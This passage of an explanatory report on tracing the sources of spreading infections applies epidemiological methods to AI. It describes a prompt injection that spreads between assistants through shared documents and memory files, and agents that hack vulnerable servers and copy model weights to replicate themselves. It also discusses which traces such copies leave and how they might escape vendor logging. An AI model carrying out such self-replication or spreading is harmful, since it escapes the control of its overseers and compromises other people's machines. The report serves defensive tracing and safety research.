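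Their method counts the orders in which the infection could have spread from each candidate source. Suppose three infected machines form a line, X–Y–Z. An infection that started at Y could have reached X first or Z first, which gives two orders. An infection that started at X must have reached Y and then Z, which gives only one. If each order is equally likely, Y is twice as likely as X to be the source.

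Shah and Zaman call this count rumour centrality. For N infected machines in a network without loops, the rumour centrality of a candidate is:

N! / (the product of all N branch sizes)

A machine's branch consists of the machine itself and everything beyond it, as seen from the candidate. If every machine in the wider network has the same number of links, and the infection crosses every link at the same rate, the machine with the highest count is the most likely source.

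In the ten-computer example, B has a count of 10!/(10 × 3 × 2 × 3), or 20,160. The true source, A, has a count of 10!/(10 × 9 × 3 × 2 × 3), or 2,240. Under these assumptions, the method gives B a 41% chance of being the source and A less than 5%. A also ranks below C, D and E, because the method gives higher chances to machines in the middle of the map and A is at the edge.

In an endless network without loops, even the best possible guess at the source is usually wrong. If each machine has three links, the chance of picking the exact source settles at 25% as the infection grows. With two links per machine, the network is a line and the chance falls towards zero. Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, show that more links raise the chance to at most about 31%.

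The chance of correctly identifying the source can never exceed 50% in these networks. Once the source has infected one neighbour, the two machines have the same number of uninfected neighbours and are equally likely to infect them, so the later spread cannot show which of the two was infected first.

Near misses are much more common. With three links per machine, the formula in the 2011 paper implies that the guess is one of the first four infected machines 81% of the time. An investigator therefore has a reasonable chance of finding the source by checking a few machines around the guess.

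The chance of finding the source also depends on the shape of the network. In simulations with 400 infected machines, Shah and Zaman found the exact source 16% of the time in an artificial network with many shortcuts, and 3% of the time in a model of the US power grid. But in some networks that branch more slowly, the chance of finding it approaches 100% as the infection grows.

Even one pair of timestamps can identify the source. In the example, A's only link is to B. If a log shows that A was infected before B, A must be the source, because an infection from anywhere else would have had to pass through B. If the investigator has accurate infection times for every machine, the source is the machine infected first. These times may be unavailable, for example if malware stays dormant and then disables the machine.

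Data from several outbreaks with the same source can partly make up for missing times. *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (2025), a survey of this research, reports that combining maps of different rumours from one source can significantly raise the chance of finding it. An investigator could likewise combine maps of several cascades of AI copies that share a source.

### Shai-Hulud and the first account

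JavaScript developers download packages of reusable code from the npm registry, which records when each version was published and by which account. These records gave investigators of the Shai-Hulud worm the kind of timestamps that Shah and Zaman's problem leaves out. The worm stole credentials from developers who installed an infected package, then used those credentials to publish infected versions of other packages the developers could change.

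The security company ReversingLabs detected the worm on 15 September 2025. The first compromised package it could identify was version 0.0.3 of rxnt-authentication, published on 14 September at 17:58:50 UTC. Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack* quotes the company as saying that the package's maintainer account, techsupportrxnt, can be considered Patient Zero.

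The infected version of the first package had been available for 31 hours when OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, published a warning, *MAL-2025-47345* (2025), at 01:20 UTC on 16 September. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages the same day.

The earliest known package isn't necessarily the first, because investigators may have missed an earlier one. ThaiCERT's *“Shai-hulud” Worm Spreads via NPM Packages to Steal Data and Self-Propagate* (2025) describes rxnt-authentication more cautiously, as the "suspected" Patient Zero. ThaiCERT and Help Net Security both rely on ReversingLabs for the identification, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

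Publication times don't show which package infected which developer either. To find that out, an investigator would need to know what each developer had installed before their account published an infected version.

Accounts differ more about who discovered the worm. TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* credits the security company Socket. Said, in *Shai-Hulud*, writes that researchers identified it on 14 September, a day before ReversingLabs says it detected the worm. Said also writes that Daniel dos Santos Pereira first spotted it in another package, @ctrl/tinycolor. These differences show that a worm may not have started in the package where someone first noticed it, but they don't affect the search for the origin.

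The next step back was to find out how the attacker got into techsupportrxnt. ThaiCERT suggests that someone may have tricked the account's owner. Red Hot Cyber's *Supply Chain Wormable?* mentions two possible explanations, a phishing email and a vulnerable GitHub Action (an automated script on the code-hosting site GitHub). Neither source establishes how the attacker got in.

Two earlier incidents were obvious candidates for the worm's source. According to a timeline by the security company UpGuard, attackers added malware to a popular npm tool in late August, and the malware stole developers' credentials and posted them publicly on GitHub. In early September, a phishing campaign impersonated npm to trick developers into updating their login settings. UpGuard lists both incidents as related to the worm. Help Net Security asks whether the August theft, known as s1ngularity, was a prelude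 to the worm.

The timing and similar methods make a connection plausible but don't prove it. Better evidence would be a record showing that the August malware had stolen credentials for techsupportrxnt, or that the account's owner had entered a password on the phishing site.

Suspending the first account would not have been enough to stop the worm, because it already had credentials from other developers. According to Krebs on Security, it also posted stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories with "Shai-Hulud" in their names. Investigators could find victims by searching for that name, but anyone else could do the same and use any credentials that still worked. Each set of working credentials was therefore a possible source of new infections, much like a downloaded copy of leaked weights, although credentials, unlike weights, can be revoked. OSV advised anyone who had installed the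 package to use a different computer to replace every password and key stored on the affected one.

Each later wave has to be traced separately. Checkmarx's *NPM Hit By Shai-Hulud, The Self-Replicating Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports a second, more aggressive variant on 24 November 2025, and the security company Akamai attributes another, on 11 May 2026, to a group called TeamPCP. The new variants resemble earlier versions, which suggests that whoever made each one had access to the older code or knew how it worked. The resemblance doesn't establish that TeamPCP launched the first wave, or that the new infections came from accounts compromised in September.

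## An instruction that spread between AI assistants through shared documents

The worms in the last section copied their own code, whereas *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a study from September 2026, describes the spread of an instruction that AI assistants hold in their memory files. No model weights are moved and no new assistants are created, so the study's values of R and k apply to the instruction, not to AI copies.

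The study is still relevant to tracing AI copies because the researchers had a log of every document each assistant read and wrote. Unlike the investigators of Shai-Hulud, they could use this log to draw a transmission tree showing a probable parent for most infected assistants, and to measure how uneven the spread was.

### Twelve simulated outbreaks

Each person in the simulations has one assistant, which runs on the personal agent software OpenClaw. The assistants have private memories and can't message each other. They read, write and edit files when their users ask, and the users exchange files as colleagues or friends would.

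An attacker plants an instruction in a document. It combines a goal of the attacker's choosing with directions for passing the goal on. To spread, it has to get through three steps:

1. An assistant reads the document and saves the instruction to memory.
2. Later, when its user asks for a different document, the assistant includes the instruction in it.
3. Another user's assistant reads that document and saves the instruction in turn.

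Most of the experiments used groups of 3 to 12 assistants, which are too small for long chains. The researchers also built three communities of 30 people, with about 190 tasks spread over up to 60 time steps. In each community, three documents carried the instruction at the start, each held by a different assistant. The researchers ran every community once with each of four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-OSS-120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro), for a total of 12 runs. The task schedule and the three starting points were the same for all four models.

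The runs ended after 51 to 55 steps, when there were no assistants left to infect or the instruction had no way to reach those that remained. By then the instruction had reached 60–80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% with Kimi-K2.6 and 90–100% with the other two models. Another AI model judged whether memories and documents contained the instruction, and the researchers found no errors when they checked its labels by hand.

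### Working out who infected whom

The logs recorded which documents an assistant had read, but not which of them had infected it, so the researchers inferred this from timing. They dated each infection to the first step at which the assistant either saved the attacker's goal or wrote an infected document. They then took the most recent document it had read before that step, counting only the starting documents and documents by assistants that were already infected, and treated that document's author as the parent.

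Suppose an assistant reads a report from Ana's assistant at step 12 and a budget from Ben's assistant at step 15, then saves the goal at step 16. If Ana's and Ben's assistants were both already infected, Ben's is the parent. If Ben's was still clean, the rule skips the budget, and Ana's assistant is the parent.

For 24 of the links, the AI judge had examined the document that the rule picked out, and 23 of those documents were infected. This is encouraging, but 24 links is a small sample from 12 runs with 318 infected assistants in total. The true share of links that pass through a clean document could plausibly be as high as a fifth.

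An assistant that has read two infected documents could have picked up the instruction from the earlier one, so the later one isn't necessarily the source. This was probably uncommon, since 90% of infected assistants, excluding those that held the starting documents, had read no document judged infected before the one that infected them. But the judge didn't examine every document, so some earlier exposures may be missing from this figure.

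When the rule is wrong, it could make the spread look more uneven than it was. An author whose documents circulate widely is more likely to have written the last one an assistant read, so the rule would credit that author with infections that others caused.

The rule also leaves some infections untraced. In the run with the worst coverage, it could not link 42% of infected assistants to any of the three starting documents, even though the researchers had logs that few real investigators would have.

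### A few prolific spreaders

Of the 318 infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, and the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. Chance alone would produce some of this unevenness. If all the assistants had been equally infectious and had averaged 0.8 onward infections each, about 45% would have infected nobody, and the top 20% would have caused about 56% of transmissions. The observed spread was more uneven than that, but less uneven than the spread of COVID-19. The k for all 12 runs together is 0.79, compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 that Nielsen and colleagues give for COVID-19.

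Some assistants also infected nobody because they were infected near the end of a run and had little time to spread the instruction. But timing explains only part of the pattern. Among assistants infected by step 30, 43% infected nobody and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions.

The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 assistants directly, and each had the most readers in its run. Among assistants with at least five tasks, 93% of the well-connected ones caught the instruction, compared with 92% of the rest, so widely read assistants were no easier to infect. They spread it further because more assistants opened their documents. An investigator who didn't yet know who had infected whom could therefore start with the most widely read assistants, much as the pooled contact lists in the COVID-19 simulations pointed to the people with the most contacts.

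Some starting documents also led to more infections than others. The researchers use "lineage" to mean all the assistants infected, directly or indirectly, from one starting document. In 10 of the 12 runs, a single lineage contained more than half of the infected assistants, and the median share for the largest lineage was 73%. Removing one of the three documents at the start might have prevented most of an outbreak or very little of it, depending on which one was removed.

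*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives R and k for each model. The last column of this table shows the ratio 1 + 1/k, derived above for COVID-19, calculated from the paper's values of k. This column is not in the paper.

| Model | R, infected by step 15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 | k | Siblings found backward for each child found forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
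| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | above 1,000 | 1.0 |

R starts above 1 for every model, then falls below 1 as uninfected assistants run out. The average over a whole run must be below 1, because each infected assistant has at most one parent and those infected by a starting document have none. If that average is 0.8, searching forward from a random infected assistant finds an average of 0.8 others. Going back one step to its parent, and then to the other assistants that parent infected, finds an average of 3 siblings with Kimi-K2.6 but only 0.8 with GPT-5.6 Luna, where no assistant infected more than three others.

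The advantage of going back one step therefore depends on the model, at least in these runs, but it's less clear that the difference would persist over more runs. The R of 2.12 for Kimi-K2.6 comes from 25 assistants that infected 53 others, and one assistant was responsible for 19 of the 53. Without it, R would be 1.4, and the spread would look much more even. Infected assistants using Kimi-K2.6 or GPT-5.6 Luna put the attacker's goal into new documents about half as often as those using the other two models, yet Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna are at opposite ends of the table. With three runs per model, one document that happened to reach many readers could account for much of the gap.

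The values also depend on the simulated communities. The researchers used a program to set who shared files with whom, and configured it so that outbreaks would neither die out at once nor reach everyone too easily. For example, every assistant could catch the instruction through two to six separate documents. The networks had overlapping social circles but no pronounced hubs, and the researchers suggest testing networks with such hubs. A company where everyone opens the same template would probably have a smaller k than any in the table, which would favour backward tracing.

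### When the source is a file

In one of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs, an assistant wrote an infected document at step 5. Over the next 41 steps, 14 assistants caught the instruction directly from that document. They passed it to 8 more, so the document accounts for 22 of the run's 30 infections. It kept spreading the instruction for unusually long, since the median delay between an assistant writing an infected document and a reader catching the instruction from it was only 3 steps.

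Those 14 assistants led to only 8 further infections between them, so an investigator who traced forward from one of the 14 would find 0.6 further infections on average. Tracing back to the document and then forward through every assistant that had read it would find all of the other 21.

At step 6, the investigator would have had to remove the document to prevent the 14 direct infections. Stopping its author would have prevented none of them, because the document was already written and other people's assistants were going to open it. Clearing an infected assistant's memory would not have been enough either, because the assistant could pick up the instruction again from the next infected document it read.

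The holder of the source may not be infected. In another DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, an assistant read its starting document but never adopted the instruction. Three other assistants later read the same document and adopted it. These three and the 22 assistants infected downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. An investigator who traced back only through infected assistants would find three separate founders and no link between them, because the link was a document first held by an uninfected assistant. Similarly, Witty's Patient Zero launched the worm without running it.

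A file can also restart an outbreak that seems to have ended. In a GPT-OSS-120B run, one lineage infected no assistants between steps 11 and 34, then infected five more. The median interval between an infection and the infections it caused was 10 steps, so an investigator could have waited two such intervals, seen no new cases and closed the investigation too early.

Removing the original file works only if agents haven't already made their own versions of it. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that take small programs from a shared library, write new ones modelled on them, and add those to the library. The researchers planted malicious programs, let the agents work, and then removed the planted programs. The infection continued with three of the six models tested. In the worst case, with Qwen3, 68% of tasks in the fifth round still added a new malicious program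 because the agents were imitating each other's versions. The agents had also given these versions new names, so a search for the planted programs' names would miss them.

The longest chain in *Share-Borne AI Virus* passed through eight assistants between steps 5 and 44, each infected by a document that the previous one had written. By the end of that chain, deleting the first document would have done nothing to stop the instruction from spreading, because later documents also carried it.

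### The service that repaired the instruction

In these runs, an infected assistant sent its new documents to a service run by the attacker, which put a complete copy of the instruction back into each one. Without this service, the instruction would have degraded as assistants summarised it or left parts out. The results therefore don't show how well assistants spread an instruction unaided.

The researchers tested a version without the service on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in small groups. One starting document led 21% of assistants to save both the goal and the directions for spreading it. In similar small groups with the service, the figure ranged from 32% to 71–73% across the four main models. The instruction was lost mainly because assistants that already had it in memory left it out of documents they wrote. They omitted it from about a third of documents at the first step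 of a chain and about two thirds at the next two steps. The paper gives no k for this version, so it's unknown whether the spread would have been more or less uneven.

The service also matters for tracing, because at least 96% of the infected assistants in both the small and the large groups sent it one or more documents. An investigator who found the service's address in one assistant's records could search the other assistants' network traffic for it. That would find most of the infected assistants without having to work out which assistant infected which. The researchers don't test such a search, though they recommend limiting which outside addresses assistants can contact. An instruction that spread without a service would leave no shared address, and investigators would have to rely on logs of which assistant read which document.

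### What "Mind Viruses" measured

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues also followed ideas and instructions from agent to agent, but their agents talked to each other directly. In their main test of long chains, an infected agent exchanges messages with an uninfected one, and the researchers check whether the second agent's files now contain the idea. The newly infected agents then meet the next group.

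This study did not measure unevenness, and its design rules out the main cause. The researchers fixed the number of meetings in each generation and divided them equally among the infected agents, so no agent could become a superspreader by meeting far more agents than the others did. If there were ten meetings and two infected agents, each infected agent had five. The results are average infection rates for each generation, which are not enough to calculate k.

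Most infected agents saved the instruction in the file that OpenClaw-style software loads at the start of every session, and these infected 55% of the agents they met. The 12% that saved it in some other file infected only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it. If every agent met the same number of others, this difference would produce very little superspreading, raising the ratio of siblings to children from 1 to about 1.06. The much higher ratios for three of the models in *Share-Borne AI Virus* probably result more from how many readers each document had.

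Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for this kind of spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After setting aside a large spam campaign, they searched about 700,000 posts and found roughly 2,000 in which about 400 accounts tried to start something self-spreading. Several groups of similar posts at first looked like successful spread, but one or a few accounts had written most of the posts in each group.

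The most prominent example was a request for agents to post in a particular forum and pass the invitation on. Seven accounts, probably all run by one person, posted it at matching intervals. A few other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did. The researchers describe their analysis as rough, and it can't rule out spread that their search terms missed. Still, the pattern fits a source that keeps adding new cases while R is far below 1.

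## Models that copied themselves from machine to machine

The attacker's instruction in *Share-Borne AI Virus* travelled as text between assistants that were already running. An agent that copies model weights instead has to get control of another machine, move a file of many gigabytes there and start the model. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether agents could do all of this without human help, and published the results in May 2026 as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

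### Palisade's experiment

Each run used a host machine, where the agent worked, and a target machine with a vulnerable website. The agent received a single prompt with instructions to break into the target, find login details there, and install a model together with the software that lets the model act as an agent. Palisade counted a run as successful if the newly installed model answered requests.

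| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% |

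The agents installed Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. Claude and GPT run on servers their developers control, and the agents had no access to those weights. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well a stronger model handles the task, not how often Claude copied itself. The success rate rose quickly between releases, from 6% of runs for Opus 4, released in May 2025.

The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused. Refusals matter for estimating spread, because a copy that refuses to copy itself has no descendants. If we include those runs, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 7% of runs instead of 19%.

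Palisade also tested whether the copies could make further copies. In the laboratory version, the researchers saved a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, then ran that copy against a new target. It succeeded in 9% of runs at the second hop and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. At the third hop the model refused in 327 of 421 runs, and the other 94 produced six working copies. The targets differed from hop to hop, so the falling rate doesn't show that the copies were getting worse.

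The other version used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine, and it copied itself to the second. That copy then copied itself to the third machine, and the third copied itself to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers stopped the chain there, with the last copy still working. One chain shows that this can happen but not how often. If each hop has a one-in-three chance of success and each copy gets one try, a three-hop chain should succeed about once in 27 attempts.

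Palisade made the task easier in several ways. Each website had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as firewalls or intrusion detection. An agent that got into the website could also find login details for the whole machine, which is rare on real sites. The prompt named the target, and every target had enough processing power and disk space to run the model. An agent on the open internet would have to find such machines itself, which Palisade thinks is probably the main obstacle to real-world copying. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks to The Guardian. He still thought this was probably the first time a model had broken into a server and copied itself there.

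### Small models on cheap devices

Palisade's copies needed data-centre processors, which few machines have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) consider whether a model could instead spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. They think small models may be months away from doing this. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities.

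Their experiments tested separate parts of the process. In one, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, set up the software needed to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, the researchers linked 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a larger model, Gemma4-26B, across all of them. The boxes produced one token (a word or part of a word) about every two and a half seconds.

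The test closest to replication used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. The model GLM-5.2 started on one device and spread to all eight in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* notes that the researchers had left the devices without password protection.

GLM-5.2 wasn't copying itself either. It has 744 billion parameters, takes up more than a terabyte and ran on a separate server throughout, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. None of the other open-weight models in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

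In the experiments, a large model spread a small one, and small models did some of the steps. The forecast that a small model will soon do all of them assumes that models of up to 30 billion parameters will keep improving at their historical rate on an index of general capability, which would bring them to GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. Even at that level, they would still have to get past real security, which the researchers did not test.

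Outside experts disagreed about how much this matters. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper but saw "vendor exaggeration" in it. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a worm that can improvise might take over devices its author never planned for. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois says the results match similar findings but cautions that nobody has independently verified them. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, thinks the threat is less new than it seems.

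### Traces of a hop

A copy of this kind leaves several traces, and different parties hold them.

| Trace | Who could see it | Use in a backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Very large transfer | Network operators and hosting companies at either end | Gives the sender's address, which is the parent's if the weights came directly from it |
| Login with stolen or reused credentials | Owner of the new machine | Gives the address the login came from, and may link machines that accepted the same credentials |
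| New inference server (the software that runs the model) | Owner of the machine, or a hosting company that monitors processor use | Dates the start of the copy |
| Rented machine | Hosting company and payment provider | Leads to an account and a means of payment |

An investigator tracing Palisade's chain across continents back from the last copy would have needed records from three hosting companies. The company that rented out the machine in India could have seen a login and a large transfer arriving from Finland. A second company ran both the Finnish and the American machines, so its records would have covered the hop between them. The investigator would then have had to ask a third company, in Canada, to get from the American machine to the first one. If any of the three had kept no records, the trace would have stopped there.

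How noticeable the transfer is depends on the network. The Qwen3.5-122B weights are about 119 GB, and sending them within an hour takes about 260 megabits a second. O'Reilly thinks this would stand out on a company network. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* replies in effect that large transfers and new inference servers are routine where people work with AI, and that the agents used several transfer methods. Both could be right, but a model that needs powerful processors will mostly end up on networks used for AI work, where it's harder to notice.

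Tracing the transfer of the weights doesn't always lead to the parent. In some of Palisade's runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from its host. An investigator who traced that download would reach a library that a very large number of people use. The login would then be the best remaining evidence of which machine made the copy.

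Failed attempts also leave evidence. Opus 4.5 got the weights onto the target in 32 of 37 runs, but only six of these produced a working copy. The other 26 left a full set of unusable weights on the target. A search for running models would miss these machines, but their transfer and login records could lead to the same parent as the records from a working copy.

The agents' own records are less reliable. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a prototype worm on a network of 33 virtual machines. The worm can rewrite its own code after taking over a machine, so the researchers didn't accept its logs as proof of where it had spread. An investigator would want records the agent doesn't control, such as those from network equipment or the hosting company.

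What a copy inherits could still help with tracing. In one of Anthropic's tests, according to Scripps News, copies received notes from earlier attempts, and their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If each copy adds to the notes before passing them on, and none edits or deletes earlier entries, the notes on two seized devices might show where their lines of descent separated, as the leftover bytes did in Witty's packets.

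Spreading one model over many devices creates a different kind of trace. The 15 TV boxes had to keep exchanging data to produce each token, so traffic from any one of them would lead to the other 14. Together they ran only one copy, so an investigator who counted machines would overestimate R. In the test with eight simulated devices, the spread depended on the separate server that ran GLM-5.2. Like the attacker's service that repaired infected documents, that server could have helped investigators locate every copy through its logs. A worm made only of small models would have no such server.

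### Agents made of text files

The text files that define an OpenClaw agent total about 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth the size of the file Palisade's agents moved. To copy itself, the agent needs to open an account with a hosting service, upload the files, install the freely available OpenClaw software and start it. The new agent then calls a hosted model, as the original did. Agents that spread this way are called personality self-replicators.

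The upload is too small for a network operator to notice, and the new server looks like any other small web application that calls a model. The hosting company has little reason to investigate unless someone complains.

The model's vendor is much better placed to trace copies. It receives the text of the agent's files with every call, and it runs the model that writes the commands for making the copy. If parent and child use the same vendor, its logs could contain the parent's command to set up a new server and, a few minutes later, the first call from that server. This would be direct evidence that the parent made the child, whereas COVID-19 tracers rarely had direct evidence of who infected whom. A vendor that keeps such logs could also find and suspend the account that made the calls.

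These advantages disappear if a copy switches to another vendor or to an open-weight model on a rented machine. The first vendor would then see no further copies and might wrongly conclude that the copying had stopped. Agents also rewrite their memory files as they work, so a search for identical text will find recent copies more easily than distantly related ones. Payments offer another way to trace the copies, because servers and model calls usually cost money, though some hosting services have free tiers.

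Some cascades would appear in a vendor's logs only at the start. When Opus 4.6 installed Qwen on a target, Anthropic could in principle have seen the calls that directed the work. If that copy of Qwen had then made more copies, Anthropic would not have seen it do so. An investigator tracing back from a later copy would find only Qwen models until reaching the Claude session that installed the first one.

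### Tracing speed against copying speed

A COVID-19 generation took 4 to 6 days, and a tracer in Rotterdam needed about one working day to follow up a patient, or roughly a fifth of a generation. For a model that takes 54 minutes per hop between machines, a fifth of a generation is about 11 minutes.

The next table shows how many generations pass while an investigator completes a trace. The figures for TV boxes use Anthropic's shortest and longest estimates, as reported by Tom's Hardware, for setting up a model at the speed of those boxes. They leave out the time to find and take over a device, so the real intervals would be longer.

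| Time per generation | One-hour trace | One-day trace | One-week trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 minutes (Palisade's chain) | 1.1 | 27 | 188 |
| 28 hours (Qwen3.5-9B on TV boxes) | 0.04 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 150 hours (Gemma4-26B on TV boxes) | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The prototype worm on 33 machines probably falls between the first two rows. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it ran 15 times for seven days each, reaching an average of 20.4 machines and up to seven generations. This implies that the longest chain took a day or less per generation. But in the main experiments the worm used a shared pool of processors, so it didn't have to set up a model on each new machine.

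How many copies a trace can still prevent after those generations depends on R. If R is 0.8, a copy has on average only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, descendants in the tenth generation after it. After n generations, the share of a copy's expected descendants that a trace can still prevent is Rⁿ, because all of its descendants add up to an average of R/(1 − R), and those that come after generation n add up to Rⁿ × R/(1 − R).

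When each generation takes 54 minutes, an investigator who shuts down the whole cascade after an hour prevents 78% of the descendants the detected copy would have had. Shutting it down after nine hours prevents about 11%, and after a day 0.25%, because the cascade has almost died out on its own. On TV boxes, where each generation takes 28 hours, a shutdown after a week-long trace still prevents 26%.

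If R is 1.2 instead, after a day at Palisade's speed the latest generation has about 130 new copies for each copy at the start. So a trace that takes a day will usually be too late to prevent much spread when R is below 1, and will fall far behind the spread when R is above 1. Detection may take longer than the trace. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which is about 270 generations at that speed.

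R could easily exceed 1 if targets were as weak as Palisade's. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27% of its runs, counting refusals as failures, so a copy that made four attempts would average slightly more than one new copy, perhaps within an afternoon. R would stay below 1 only if suitable machines were hard to find or defenders removed copies within hours.

A slow trace is still worthwhile when the source keeps starting new cascades. Suppose someone with a leaked set of weights starts ten cascades a day and R is 0.8, which adds about 50 copies a day. If an investigator takes a week to find and stop that person, about 350 copies are made in the meantime, but the trace prevents 50 more for every day the person would have continued. Each extra day of tracing adds another 50 copies, but that daily number doesn't compound as it would if R were above 1.

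The other reason is that old copies may keep running. Most of those 350 would have stopped making new copies, but they could still be using other people's machines or carrying out whatever task they were given. Tracing back to the source and then forward through its cascades can find them weeks later if the logs still exist. Some might also start copying again. The prototype worm used public security advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training ended, so a copy with no suitable targets today could have some after the next advisory.

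### How uneven the copying might be

Palisade's chain could not provide the missing estimate of k for AI copies, because each copy had only one target to attack and so could make at most one copy of itself.

Suppose that all copies are equally capable, make new copies at the same steady average rate, and face the same chance of removal every hour. Defenders will still remove some before they have copied themselves, while others will survive long enough to make several copies. If R is 0.8, a copy has a 0.8/1.8, or 44%, chance of making another copy before it is removed, and a 56% chance of being removed first. The chance of making exactly x copies is therefore 0.44ˣ × 0.56. This is a negative binomial distribution with k = 1, so a backward search finds, on average, two siblings for every child that a forward search finds, even though no copy is better at spreading than any other.

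Differences between machines would make k smaller. In the test network of *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, five of the 33 machines counted as powerful enough to run a model, and the worm launched additional copies when it took one over. In an extreme case, copies would land on all 33 machines equally often, but only those on the five powerful machines could spread. With R at 0.8, each of those five would average 5.3 new copies. A backward search would then find 6.6 siblings for each child found by a forward search, which corresponds to a k of about 0.18, within the range for COVID-19. The advantage of searching backward would shrink if copies on the other machines could spread too.

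This argument doesn't apply to Palisade's design, in which every working copy already runs on a powerful machine. A shortage of such machines would lower R there but wouldn't necessarily make the spread less even. Credentials could still make it less even, because one operator with passwords for several hundred machines could start a copy on each, and a copy that landed on an administrator's computer might find keys to an entire data centre.

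Other things would make k larger. At 54 minutes per transfer, a copy that makes others one at a time can make at most about 27 in a day. If copies run on machines rented for a fixed period, they will all have about the same time to spread. Defenders are also likely to notice the most prolific copies first, because a machine that sends out 119 GB ten times in a day has sent more than a terabyte.

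## Leaked weights: which model it is and who let it out

In late January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face without saying who had made it. An anonymous post on the message board 4chan linked to the files the same day. In users' tests, the model came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark.

VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reports a few clues to the model's origin. The upload page specified the same prompt format (the layout a model expects its input to have) as models from Mistral, an AI company in Paris. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether the model's name, "miqu", stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Some users suspected that Mistral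 itself had leaked the model, and others blamed a rogue employee or customer.

These were weak clues, since anyone can copy a prompt format or choose a suggestive name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, settled the question a few days later when he wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released, so that the company could start working with a few selected customers.

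Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee. He also didn't say how the watermark worked, or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. If every customer's copy had the same watermark, it could show only that the model was Mistral's. If each customer's copy had its own watermark, it could identify the customer, but Mistral would probably have needed other evidence to know that an employee was responsible.

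An investigator who finds unauthorised copies of a model must establish which model they derive from and who let it out.

### Comparing the weights

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face list no parent model, and that nobody verifies the parents that uploaders do list.

Someone who has the files can compare them with known models. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, rely on the fact that the units in a neural network layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, doesn't change how the model behaves. If two models start training from different random weights, there is no reason for unit 5 in one to resemble unit 5 in the other. But if one model was made by fine-tuning the other, which means training it further, its unit 5 still mostly resembles the original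 unit 5.

The test has five steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models, and list the weights of each unit.
2. Measure how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other.
3. Pair the units off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order.
5. Repeat this for every layer and combine the results.

Step 4 uses a rank correlation. If a layer has h units, and d is the difference in position between the two units in a pair, then:

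r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (h(h² − 1))

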